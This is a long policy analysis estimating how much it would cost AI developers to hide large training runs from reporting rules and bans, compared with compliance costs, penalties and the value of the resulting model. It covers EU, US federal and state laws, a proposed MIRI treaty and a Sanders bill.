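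If k compared runs that produce equally good models, it would therefore be higher still. At $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, an open developer could match the $31 million secret model for about $6.4 million and the $3.8 billion one for about $21 million, which makes k about 5 and 180. These estimates of k are probably too high. Developers often overtrain models on purpose because smaller models are cheaper to run, and Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh when the overtraining is modest. In the two conditions for evasion, the loss of quality can count as either a higher k or a lower value of the secret model, W(X), but not both.

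Rahman concludes that spread-out training could produce models as capable as today's best, but this is hard to reconcile with the adjusted figures. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 24 times the adjusted size of the $3.8 billion secret run, which would use roughly as much compute as GPT-4, a 2023 model, is estimated to have used. The secret model would still be better than GPT-4 because training methods have improved since then. The developer could also add training in step-by-step reasoning, the kind that probably turned GPT-4o into o1, and Rahman considers this easier to spread between sites than the main run. But a developer with access to a large data centre could use the same methods, starting from a stronger model.

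### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody has trained a model on small scattered sites with anywhere near 10^25 FLOP, let alone 10^26. Rahman fitted the main efficiency terms to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The simulations extend them by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. Rahman describes most of these extensions as pessimistic about what the developer could achieve, and Covenant-72B did better than several of the simulator's original assumptions. However, more cautious assumptions about the losses from dividing a model between sites would cut the adjusted compute of a very large run by about half. The effect of overtraining on quality is also uncertain. The standard formula comes from runs of no more than 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so it could overstate or understate the quality of the secret models.

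Data may run short before compute does. The largest simulated runs need tens of trillions of unique tokens, more than developers have so far collected from the open web, and the simulator assumes that the developer has them. A developer without enough text would have to repeat some of it, and the model would learn less from the repeated text. Overtraining makes the shortage worse because it takes far more text than training a larger model with the same number of FLOP.

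The two-year limit probably makes k too low for a developer in a hurry, such as one whose rivals are still training at full speed. Epoch AI finds that runs of more than about nine months are normally not worth doing, because hardware and methods improve so fast that a developer does better to start later. Finishing a run in six months takes about four times as much hardware as finishing it in two years, which means more sites and more waste. The $441 million fleet in the table, which completes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, would complete about 10^25 in six months. An open developer working at the same speed would need about $38 million of hardware, so k for a run of 10^25 FLOP would be about 12 instead of 3.

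The totals cover chips, servers and networking equipment, but not electricity, premises or staff. Electricity use rises roughly in line with the number of chips, so including it would make both kinds of run more expensive without changing k much. Including staff and premises would raise k, because many small sites take more people to run than one large site, and the developer would have to pay those people enough to keep quiet. The simulated developer also pays ordinary prices for its chips, but a real one might have to pay more if it couldn't buy them openly.

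These gaps affect the exact values of k more than how it rises with the size of the run. If the true cost of a secret run at 10^26 FLOP were only a quarter of Rahman's estimate, k would still be about 10, three times its value at 10^25. The whole curve could still move, because Google and several smaller companies are working to make spread-out training more efficient for reasons unrelated to evading rules. Their progress will lower k, while chip registers and similar measures could raise it.

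## Is a reporting rule ever worth evading?

A developer that hides a training run from a reporting rule pays the stealth premium to avoid the compliance cost, r. Rahman's simulations imply a premium of about $21 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $3.7 billion for one of 10^26. Published estimates of r are mostly below $2 million, so hiding would make sense only if disclosure hurt a developer far more than the paperwork does.

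### What it costs to comply

The US Commerce Department proposed a pure reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) to carry out Executive Order 14110. A company planning a training run above the order's threshold within the next six months would have had to email the department and then answer its detailed questions within 30 days. The department estimated that all companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were over its thresholds. President Trump revoked the order before the rule became final.

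Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that if 15 companies shared those 5,000 hours, each would spend 333. That would cost each company about $34,000 a year at about $100 an hour, the wage a Californian cost study used for lawyers. Industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also cites an executive who expected a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year, but whose company helps shops accept cryptocurrency and doesn't train large models.

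European duties cost more because they include safety work. The think tank The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest draft under negotiation in December 2023 would cost about €1 million for a model at 10^25 FLOP and €1.4 million at 10^26. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for several months at San Francisco salaries, two rounds of outside evaluation, and €360,000 of documentation and quality management. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and so had a reason to find low costs, but most of these assumptions err on the high side. A bigger weakness is that the total leaves out protection against theft, which the final Act requires for the largest models, though a developer would probably pay for much of that protection anyway.

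Some estimates for the AI Act are much higher as a share of spending. The European Commission expected the Act to add 6–10% to investment in high-risk systems, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites costs of up to €400,000, or 17% of development spending. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports an estimate from Germany's statistical office of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that for a high-risk system. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, are usually much smaller projects than a frontier model.

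Applying the percentages to a large training run would be misleading, because compliance costs don't grow in proportion to compute. The Future Society estimates that a model at 10^25 FLOP requires an investment of €234 million, and 17% of that is €40 million, which is more than the stealth premium of $21 million. But in the same analysis, ten times as much compute raises compliance costs by less than half. The €234 million also includes a whole cluster of chips at 2023 prices and a year of salaries, so a stealth premium calculated on that basis would be far higher.

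Estimates for the American state laws are less reliable. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart asked several chatbots to read an early version of New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. That version required regular outside audits, and the final law is closer to California's SB 53, so the range is best treated as a rough upper guide to either state's law.

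| Rule | Estimated cost of complying | Stealth premium at the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's proposed rule (10^26 FLOP) | $34,000 a year | $3.7 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, early version (10^26 FLOP) | Up to $280,000 in the first year | $3.7 billion |
| Draft EU AI Act, model at 10^25 FLOP | €1 million | $21 million |
| Draft EU AI Act, model at 10^26 FLOP | €1.4 million | $3.7 billion |

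Even if no authority ever found a hidden run and secrecy did not reduce the model's value, hiding a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $21 million and save about €1 million in compliance costs. Hiding would still lose money if compliance cost 15 times the estimate, or a thousand times the estimate for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Whether hiding a run costs more than reporting it depends on the run's size. At 10^24 FLOP, the stealth premium is only about $600,000, less than the Future Society's estimate of about €820,000 for compliance. If the European Union lowered its threshold to 10^24 and kept the same duties, the premium alone would no longer deter evasion, and the Commission would have to rely on fines and the commercial drawbacks of secrecy. A simple notice that took a few hundred hours would still cost less than hiding the run.

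### Not filing, or filing a false figure

A developer that trains at an ordinary data centre and doesn't file spends nothing extra on concealment, so only the penalty deters it. If not filing saves €1 million and the fine is €15 million, a 7% chance of discovery makes filing the better choice. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, whose maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, a 0.1% chance is enough. The maximum fine under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, is a weaker deterrent. If compliance cost $280,000, a developer would need to expect at least a 28% chance of paying the maximum for compliance to be worthwhile. But SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish documents, and anyone can check whether a company's safety framework is on its website.

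A developer could also declare the model but understate its compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for two estimates of compute, one based on the chips and the other on the size of the model and its data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a small discrepancy proves little, but a tenfold one would be evidence of a false report. Regulators could also compare the declared figure with electricity use, a cloud company's records, or the model's test scores. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute would merit a closer look. Because a false figure costs much less than a secret run, these checks matter more for a reporting rule than a search for hidden data centres does.

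### When disclosure itself is expensive

The official estimates mainly count staff time, but developers may worry more about what happens to the information they report. The table shows how large each worry would have to be to equal the stealth premium, again assuming that there is no penalty and that secrecy doesn't reduce the model's value. The $1.5 billion in the second row is what Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle authors' claims over pirated books.

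| What the developer fears | Size needed at 10^25 FLOP | Size needed at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A 1% chance that secrets leak from the report | $2.1 billion of damage | $370 billion of damage |
| A $1.5 billion legal settlement | 1.4 percentage points more likely because of the report | Not enough even if certain |
| Delay to a model that would earn $100 million a month | 6 days | About 3 years |
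| A 10% chance of a later ban that relies on the report | A loss of $210 million if the ban comes | A loss of $37 billion if the ban comes |

Leaks would be most harmful if reports described how a developer trains its models. A bare compute figure reveals little, but Erben and colleagues recommend that notices also cover the number and type of chips, how efficiently they run, the model's architecture and the size of the dataset. These details would help the Commission check the figure, but would also help a rival if they leaked. Regulators therefore face a trade-off, because making a report easier to verify also raises r.

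Foreign intelligence services might also take an interest in an office that holds reports from every large developer. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. By law, it would have had to keep the reports confidential unless the President decided that doing so harmed national defence. But only the harm that a report adds to existing risks should count toward r. A spy who breaks into a developer's own network may get the weights, which none of these rules require the developer to hand over. Rivals also learn training methods by hiring each other's staff. A leaked compute total seems unlikely to do $2.1 billion of damage, but a leaked training recipe might.

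Lawsuits are a more realistic way for r to exceed $21 million. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights. A detailed summary could easily make a large settlement 1.4 percentage points more likely. But a developer can't escape the duty to publish one by concealing a run's size, because the duty also applies to general-purpose models far below 10^25 FLOP. To avoid the added legal risk, it would have to keep the whole model off the European market or publish a summary with very little detail.

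Filing a report can also lead to expensive duties. The Future Society's €1 million figure includes evaluations, but not the cost of waiting if an evaluation goes badly. For a model that would earn $100 million a month, a delay of about a week costs as much as the stealth premium at 10^25 FLOP. The developer might also fear that the Commission will order the model off the market. If the model is worth $8 billion, as in the invented example, an extra 0.3% chance of losing it amounts to an expected loss of more than $21 million.

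These last two worries apply only to a model that the developer wants to sell, and such a model is hard to keep secret. Hiding the model that earns $100 million a month in open sale would lose the developer more than $21 million in the first week. A developer afraid of a six-day delay is unlikely to keep the model off the market indefinitely. For a commercial model, the lost value, V(X) − W(X), is therefore likely to be a much bigger obstacle to evasion than the hardware. A company loses less by keeping a model secret if it wants the model only for its own research.

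The fear of a later ban is harder to dismiss. Gun owners have long worried that a government could use a firearms register to confiscate their guns, and a developer might likewise expect its reports to help enforce a later ban. In the invented example, evading a ban was worth $2.2 billion. If the developer sees a 10% chance of a ban and believes that its report would make evasion impossible, it expects to lose $220 million by reporting. That is ten times the stealth premium for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but well under the $1 billion that concealment costs in the example.

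How much a report would help to enforce a ban depends on what it covers. A notice about a finished run does little to help the authority work out where the developer could hide the next one. A register of chips and their locations would be much more useful, but the AI Act and the state laws don't set one up, so this fear is weaker under them. Adding a register later would increase r for any developer that expects a ban.

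### Cheaper responses than stealth

Even a developer with a high r would usually have a better option than hiding a run. The simplest is to use slightly less compute. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could stop at the European threshold of 10^25 and save roughly €1 million in compliance and $2 million in hardware. If the trend in Charles and colleagues' experiments holds, its model's prediction error would be about 0.9% higher. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to give up nine tenths of its compute to do the same, and its error would be about 12% higher. Those experiments used much smaller models, so both percentages are rough, but only developers already close to a threshold can clearly stay under it with little increase in error.

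Developers can also look for gaps in what counts as training compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) discuss four: training an existing model further, using one model to train another, enlarging a trained model, and using more compute when the model answers questions. They estimate that using one model to train another can cut the training compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about a factor of ten, which is the ratio between the American and European thresholds. Enlarging a model can save 20–76%. Their figures come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes, so the true savings could be quite different.

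Compute used to answer questions can replace even more training compute, but the developer pays for it every time someone uses the model. This suits a company that needs a small number of very good answers better than one with millions of customers. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators count these techniques toward the threshold, for example by including later training once it exceeds 15% of the original amount. But Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of compute encourages developers to design models that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose.

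Clearer rules may make it easier for firms to stay just inside the legal limit. Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulated markets of 80 firms that learned by trial and error how closely to follow a rule. When the rule was vague, 36.7% of firms ended up just inside the limit, compared with 41.1% when it was precise. Audits with a random element and penalties tied to actual harm brought the share down to 38.0%. The firms and their payoffs are invented, so the percentages can't be applied to AI companies, but in the simulation the check on actual harm helped more than the random audits. Similarly, the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities, even if its compute is below the threshold.

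Moving abroad is of limited use for evading reporting rules. A company can escape the AI Act only by giving up its European customers. If doing so saves €1 million, it is worthwhile only if those customers bring in less than €1 million in profit. The Commerce Department's proposal covered American companies and their foreign branches, so an American company could not have avoided it by building a data centre overseas.

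A developer can also challenge a rule openly, by contesting its model's classification under the AI Act or by going to court. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a separate law that requires developers to describe their training data, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets. If a company has secrets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a lawsuit is a much cheaper way to protect them than running a fleet of hidden chips, and the company can keep selling its model while the case proceeds.

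### Do thresholds invite avoidance?

Dean Ball thinks that avoidance makes compute thresholds a poor basis for lasting regulation. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he contrasts them with American banking law, which applies stricter rules to larger banks. Banks generally want to grow, so they have a reason to accept the stricter rules. Compute, however, is a cost that developers want to reduce even without regulation, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

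Ball expects regulators to face two bad options. If they keep raising the compute threshold, it will cover only the biggest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies reach the same abilities with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, much of the industry will cross it as compute gets cheaper. Ball would still accept reporting requirements for the very largest runs, so Ball's objection is mainly to using thresholds to impose heavier duties.

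Heim and Koessler reply that less compute still means a weaker model. They regard better training methods as ordinary technical progress, not circumvention. Erben and colleagues add that developers have so far used their efficiency gains to build more powerful models instead of to shrink training runs. A rival with ten times the compute can use the same new methods as a company that stays under a threshold.

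Which side is right depends on the developer. A company competing to have the best model in the world would be foolish to give up most of its compute to save €1 million. One that wants a good, cheap model and expects to land near 10^25 FLOP has much less to lose, and Ball's argument fits it well. Heim and Koessler can partly accept this, because they want thresholds only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. But they note that improvements after the main training run can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Since they would count only the main run, some models that deserve a closer look could fall below the threshold.

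Ball raises a different problem in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. American officials had proposed that data centres check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. A customer could divide a training run among several data centres and stay below the limit at each. This would avoid the identity check but not a duty to report the model, because the total compute would be the same. A developer that then failed to report the run would be evading the reporting rule as well as avoiding the identity check. Ball doesn't worry much about leading companies doing this, but is less sure about others.

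Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that secret frontier training is "vanishingly unlikely", because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. Rahman later estimated that a secret run at the European threshold would need only $31 million of hardware, which weakens the part of this argument about cost. The conclusion still holds for a reporting rule, because the developer would gain so little by lying.

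### How developers have behaved

Companies have had some practice with these rules. In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing very large models, and it collected information this way before proposing its permanent rule. It is harder for outsiders to tell who has notified the European Commission, because the notices are not public.

The clearest European test so far is the code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Andrews writes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories can expect a "reduced administrative burden". OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta publicly refused in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.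 Both decisions were legal, because developers can demonstrate compliance in other ways.

Signing the code did not guarantee good disclosure. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Open Future, which campaigns for openness, examined what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the training data for their newest models. Each had given only a short, general description, for example that the data included publicly available information from the internet. The Commission's template calls for far more. Open Future suspects that each company was waiting for another to go first, since the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. It doubts that trade secrets were the reason, because the companies probably all use much the same public data.

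In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI denied this. The group could make the accusation because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model, which is how a disclosure law should work.

Lawmakers have made the American rules easier to follow and reduced the fines for breaking them. Before passing SB 53, California lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made summaries of internal risk assessments confidential instead of public, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). New York also reduced its penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An early version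 of the RAISE Act tied fines to a model's compute cost, at 5% for a first violation and 15% for later ones. Confidentiality lowers r, and smaller fines lower L. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, neither change matters much to a developer considering stealth, because the $3.7 billion premium is so much larger. The smaller fines matter more to a developer considering a late or incomplete report.

The European Commission's detailed procedures for testing models and imposing fines took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They include rules for protecting confidential information, which should also make cooperating less risky.

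Nobody has publicly identified a developer that secretly trained a model above a reporting threshold to avoid filing a report. The calculation predicts this, but the lack of known cases is weak evidence for the calculation, because the rules are new and a successful secret run would leave no public trace. An unannounced model isn't proof of evasion, because SB 53 doesn't require an announcement and companies have commercial reasons to keep unfinished work private.

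## When is a forbidden training run worth hiding?

A developer that evades a reporting rule saves some paperwork, while one that evades a ban gains a model it could not otherwise have. How much it gains depends on what the ban leaves legal. Two recent proposals, neither in force, differ greatly in what they would still allow.

### An international cap

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to threaten human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join.

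The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. A single A100 chip at full speed performs about 10^22 operations in a year, so even modest projects would need approval. MIRI's *Summary* adds a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which is further training after the main run. To get approval, a developer would report its code, data and estimated compute, and both the American and the Chinese inspectors on site would have to agree.

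Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. The H100 is a standard Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also track the production and sale of new chips. It would restrict research that makes training much more efficient or spreads it over many sites, because better methods would let developers do more with the compute they are still allowed.

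People could keep using existing models, many of which were trained with far more compute than the cap allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. A company that obeyed the treaty would therefore keep its best model and lose only the chance to train a better one.

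Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, each country would have to prevent forbidden runs on its own territory. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets and, as a last resort, launch cyber or military attacks on its facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for this treaty. They want it to last until researchers can make superintelligence safe, which could take decades.

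### A national ban and pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. The bill defines superintelligence partly by comparison with human abilities and partly by the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

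The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The European reporting threshold is the same figure. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it.

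Under a separate part of the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits of superintelligence, including for internal use. These traits include the ability to deceive people and the ability to help design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, quotes the first trait as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so the piece concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models.

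If the courts agreed, a developer would lose much more by obeying the bill than by obeying the treaty, because it would have to give up models it already has. Evasion would also be less expensive, because keeping a copy of a finished model takes no new training and so avoids the stealth premium that discourages secret runs. Only the difficulty of using the model and the expected penalty would discourage the developer from keeping it.

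Sanders and Casar's outline of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", meaning dissolution, for companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders's office, compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This could hurt honest developers, who can calculate a run's FLOP in advance but can't be sure what the model will be able to do. Prosecuting developers for runs that looked lawful would weaken deterrence, as other mistaken penalties do.

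### What a secret run has to be worth

Under a ban, evasion is rational if the secret model's added value over the best legal alternative at least covers its added cost plus the expected penalty, pL. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the largest legal run costs about $1 million in hardware. In Rahman's simulations, the hardware for a secret run costs $31 million for 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The table shows how much more the secret model must be worth for the developer to break even.

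| Chance of discovery (p) | Loss if discovered (L) | Extra value needed at 10^25 FLOP | Extra value needed at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $30 million | $3.8 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $130 million | $3.9 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $530 million | $4.3 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $1.03 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | $5.03 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $10.03 billion | $13.8 billion |
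| 50% | $100 billion | $50.03 billion | $53.8 billion |

At 10^25 FLOP, the cost of secrecy deters almost nobody who has a use for the model, so the penalty has to. To deter a developer that expects to gain $1 billion, the expected penalty must be at least $970 million. If being caught would cost the developer $10 billion, the authority needs about a 10% chance of finding the run. If it would cost only $1 billion, the authority needs a 97% chance. At 10^26 FLOP, the cost of secrecy would deter the same developer even if it were certain of never being caught.

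A rational evader would probably stop well short of 10^26 FLOP. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 costs nearly $3.8 billion more and roughly triples the compute, adjusted for lost quality. If the trend in Charles and colleagues' much smaller experiments holds, that would lower the model's prediction error by about 6%. A developer would have to value a slightly better model very highly to pay that much.

Companies rarely disclose what a single model earns, so we can judge only roughly whether these sums are large. California's and New York's heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, $30 million is about three weeks' revenue and $3.8 billion is more than seven years' revenue. We can also compare the sums with the cost of open runs. At $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, xAI's run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 would take about $500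 million of hardware, and xAI presumably expected the model to be worth at least that much. Both comparisons suggest that $30 million is easily affordable and that even a large developer would hesitate over $3.8 billion. But they concern companies that sell their models openly, so they probably overstate what a secret model could earn.

Whether a secret run is worthwhile depends as much on the models a developer can already use as on what it could earn. The treaty would leave existing models in use, so xAI's legal alternative would be Grok 4, not a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The $31 million secret run has an adjusted size of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/78 of Grok 4's compute. Even with better methods than xAI had in 2025, it would probably produce a worse model than Grok 4. A newcomer would have a weaker alternative in gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, but the secret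 model's adjusted compute would be only about 28% higher. So a run of 10^25 FLOP is cheap to hide, but may be worth very little to a developer with access to good existing models. It would be worth more to a developer that wanted something those models lacked, such as knowledge of a specialised field that a small amount of post-training could not supply.

Dissolution under the bill would cost a company whatever its lawful business is worth, so large developers have more to lose than small ones. If both see a 10% chance of discovery, a company worth $100 billion expects to lose $10 billion, while a start-up worth $50 million expects to lose $5 million. A group that set up a company just for the secret run would lose almost nothing if it were dissolved. The main deterrent is then prison for the founders and staff.

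### How long a secret run can take

A ban also changes the costs themselves, most of all by giving a secret developer more time. Without a ban, a slow training run is a bad idea because AI chips and training methods improve so quickly. Rahman calculates the longest sensible run with a formula from a 2022 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI:

T = 1/(gH + gS + gI)

Here gH is the growth rate of computing power per dollar, gS is the growth rate of software efficiency (how much a developer gets out of each FLOP), and gI is the growth rate of spending on AI.

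To see where this comes from, imagine a developer that needs a model by a fixed date and can choose when to start training. Starting a run of length T earlier gives the chips more time to work, but the developer has to begin with older chips, older methods and a smaller budget. If all three improve at a combined rate g, a run that starts T years before the deadline is weaker by a factor of e^(−gT) for each day it runs. Its total useful compute is therefore proportional to

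T × e^(−gT).

The derivative with respect to T is e^(−gT) × (1 − gT), which is zero when T = 1/g. A shorter run leaves available time unused, and a longer one would achieve less than a run that started later with better equipment.

The formula uses continuous growth rates, so growth by a factor of 3 per year is entered as the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. The table compares today's rates with those Rahman assumes under the MIRI treaty after corresponding with Scher and colleagues.

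| Growth per year | Today | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.37-fold | 1.06-fold |
| Software efficiency | 3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Spending | 3.5-fold | 1.03-fold |
| Combined continuous rate | 2.67 | 0.49 |
| Longest sensible run | 4.5 months | 740 days |

At today's rates, a two-year run would achieve only about a fourteenth as much as a 4.5-month run finishing on the same day, but at the slower rates it would achieve more than twice as much. A developer with a fixed budget doesn't gain from waiting for its spending to grow, so its limit at today's rates is about eight and a half months, close to Epoch AI's figure of nine months.

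Software accounts for most of the combined rate under the treaty. The treaty aims to stop methods from improving, but Rahman expects it only to slow their improvement. A secret run keeps its value longer when a ban works better on everyone else. If the research limits worked perfectly and the other two rates stayed the same, the formula would allow a run of more than 11 years, though nobody would plan one that long because the chips would wear out and the authority would have years to find them.

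A national pause wouldn't give a secret developer as much time, because foreign companies would keep improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American developer that spent two years on a secret run would finish long after foreign rivals had overtaken it. To finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in six months, it would need about $441 million of hardware instead of $31 million, which raises the extra value needed to justify breaking a 10^24 FLOP cap to about $440 million before any penalty. A temporary pause has the same effect if the developer expects it to end soon, because lawful runs would resume with newer chips before a slow secret run finished.

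### Other costs that a ban raises

The $31 million and $3.8 billion estimates assume ordinary chip prices, but a secret developer under the MIRI treaty would probably pay more. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onward and try to locate existing ones through sales records, intelligence agencies and electricity use. Rahman points out that the extra chips needed for a spread-out run are harder to obtain if a chip register covers most of the world's supply.

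Skilled staff would also be scarce. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, few enough for governments to interview many of them. The treaty would protect whistleblowers and give them confidential ways to report. It would also restrict research on distributed training, so a secret developer couldn't count on published work to make its own run cheaper.

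Prison sentences raise labour costs too. Suppose a secret run needs 100 people, each of whom expects a 10% chance of a ten-year sentence and would want $1 million for every year in prison. The developer would have to pay each of them an extra $1 million, or $100 million in total. That is more than three times the hardware cost of a secret run at 10^25 FLOP and would raise k from about 3 to 13. At 10^26 FLOP, the same $100 million would add less than 3% to the hardware bill. Heavy sentences therefore deter secret runs most where secrecy is otherwise cheap. Some people would refuse at any price, and others might join for much less because they believed in the project.

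Longer runs are also riskier. If the authority has a 2% chance each month of discovering a secret operation, it will find 11% of those that last six months and 38% of those that last two years. If discovery would cost the developer $10 billion, the expected penalty rises from about $1.1 billion to $3.8 billion. A developer can't necessarily avoid this by training faster, because that requires more chips and sites, which are easier to notice. Rahman expects that some evaders, including those training the most capable models, would still choose runs close to the time limit.

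### The value of a model that must stay secret

Developers usually make money from a model by selling access to it, and a model that can do things no legal model can do would attract attention. Its owner could try to pass it off as an older model, but this would be less convincing the better the model was. Under either proposal, large customers would also have reason to avoid a supplier that might be shut down or prosecuted.

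According to Rahman, running a model over its lifetime usually takes about as much compute as training it, give or take a factor of ten. Under the treaty, inspectors would check what the chips in large clusters were doing, so a secret developer would have to keep its chips hidden for as long as it used the model. In the example with a 2% monthly risk, two years of training followed by two years of use would give the authority a 62% chance of finding the operation.

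A company would also find it hard to profit by waiting for the ban to end. The treaty could last for decades, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. The American pause might be much shorter, but after it ended the company would need a charter and approval to release an advanced model. It would have to explain how it had trained one without submitting a plan, while training was illegal.

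A secret model is most useful to someone who doesn't need customers for it. A company might use it to design products or write software, and sell only the results. It might also use the model for AI research. Reason reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A secret developer might hope to use its first model to build a better one in the same way. But a modest model trained on scattered chips would be less helpful than Anthropic's, and the developer would still need computing power to test its ideas.

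Some developers would be attracted by the lead itself. Scher and colleagues say that a superintelligence could give an owner who controlled it unrivalled economic, military or technological power. Someone who expected even a small chance of this might put W(X) at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the certainty of losing $100 billion, the largest loss in the break-even table, would not deter them. Someone who agreed with MIRI that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would give it a negative value and wouldn't need deterring. People who think the danger is exaggerated are therefore the most likely to break a ban on superintelligence.

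The incentive to hide a forbidden training run applies mainly to very large runs, or long series of them. Nothing suggests that one secret run of 10^25 FLOP would produce superintelligence, since companies have already trained dozens of models that size without achieving it. The run's value would have to come from more ordinary uses, which secrecy limits.

### Low caps and high caps

A cap's height affects both what a developer can do lawfully and how much it gains by cheating. The next table shows the adjusted compute of Rahman's secret runs divided by the compute of the largest legal run under each of three caps. A value below 1 means the secret model would be worse than a new model the developer could train openly.

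| Hardware for the secret run | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 million | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| $6.3 million | 3.3 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| $31 million | 6.4 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| $441 million | 12 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| $3.8 billion | 21 | 2.1 | 0.21 |

Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, even a $3.8 billion secret run would produce a worse model than a legal run costing about $100 million. The inefficiency of spread-out training would be enough to deter evasion, whatever the penalty. Under a cap of 10^25, a developer would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to beat the largest legal run, and $441 million would buy only 20% more adjusted compute. A cap of 10^24 is much easier to beat. A $1.6 million secret run gains almost nothing, but a $31 million one gets more than six times the adjusted compute of the largest legal run.

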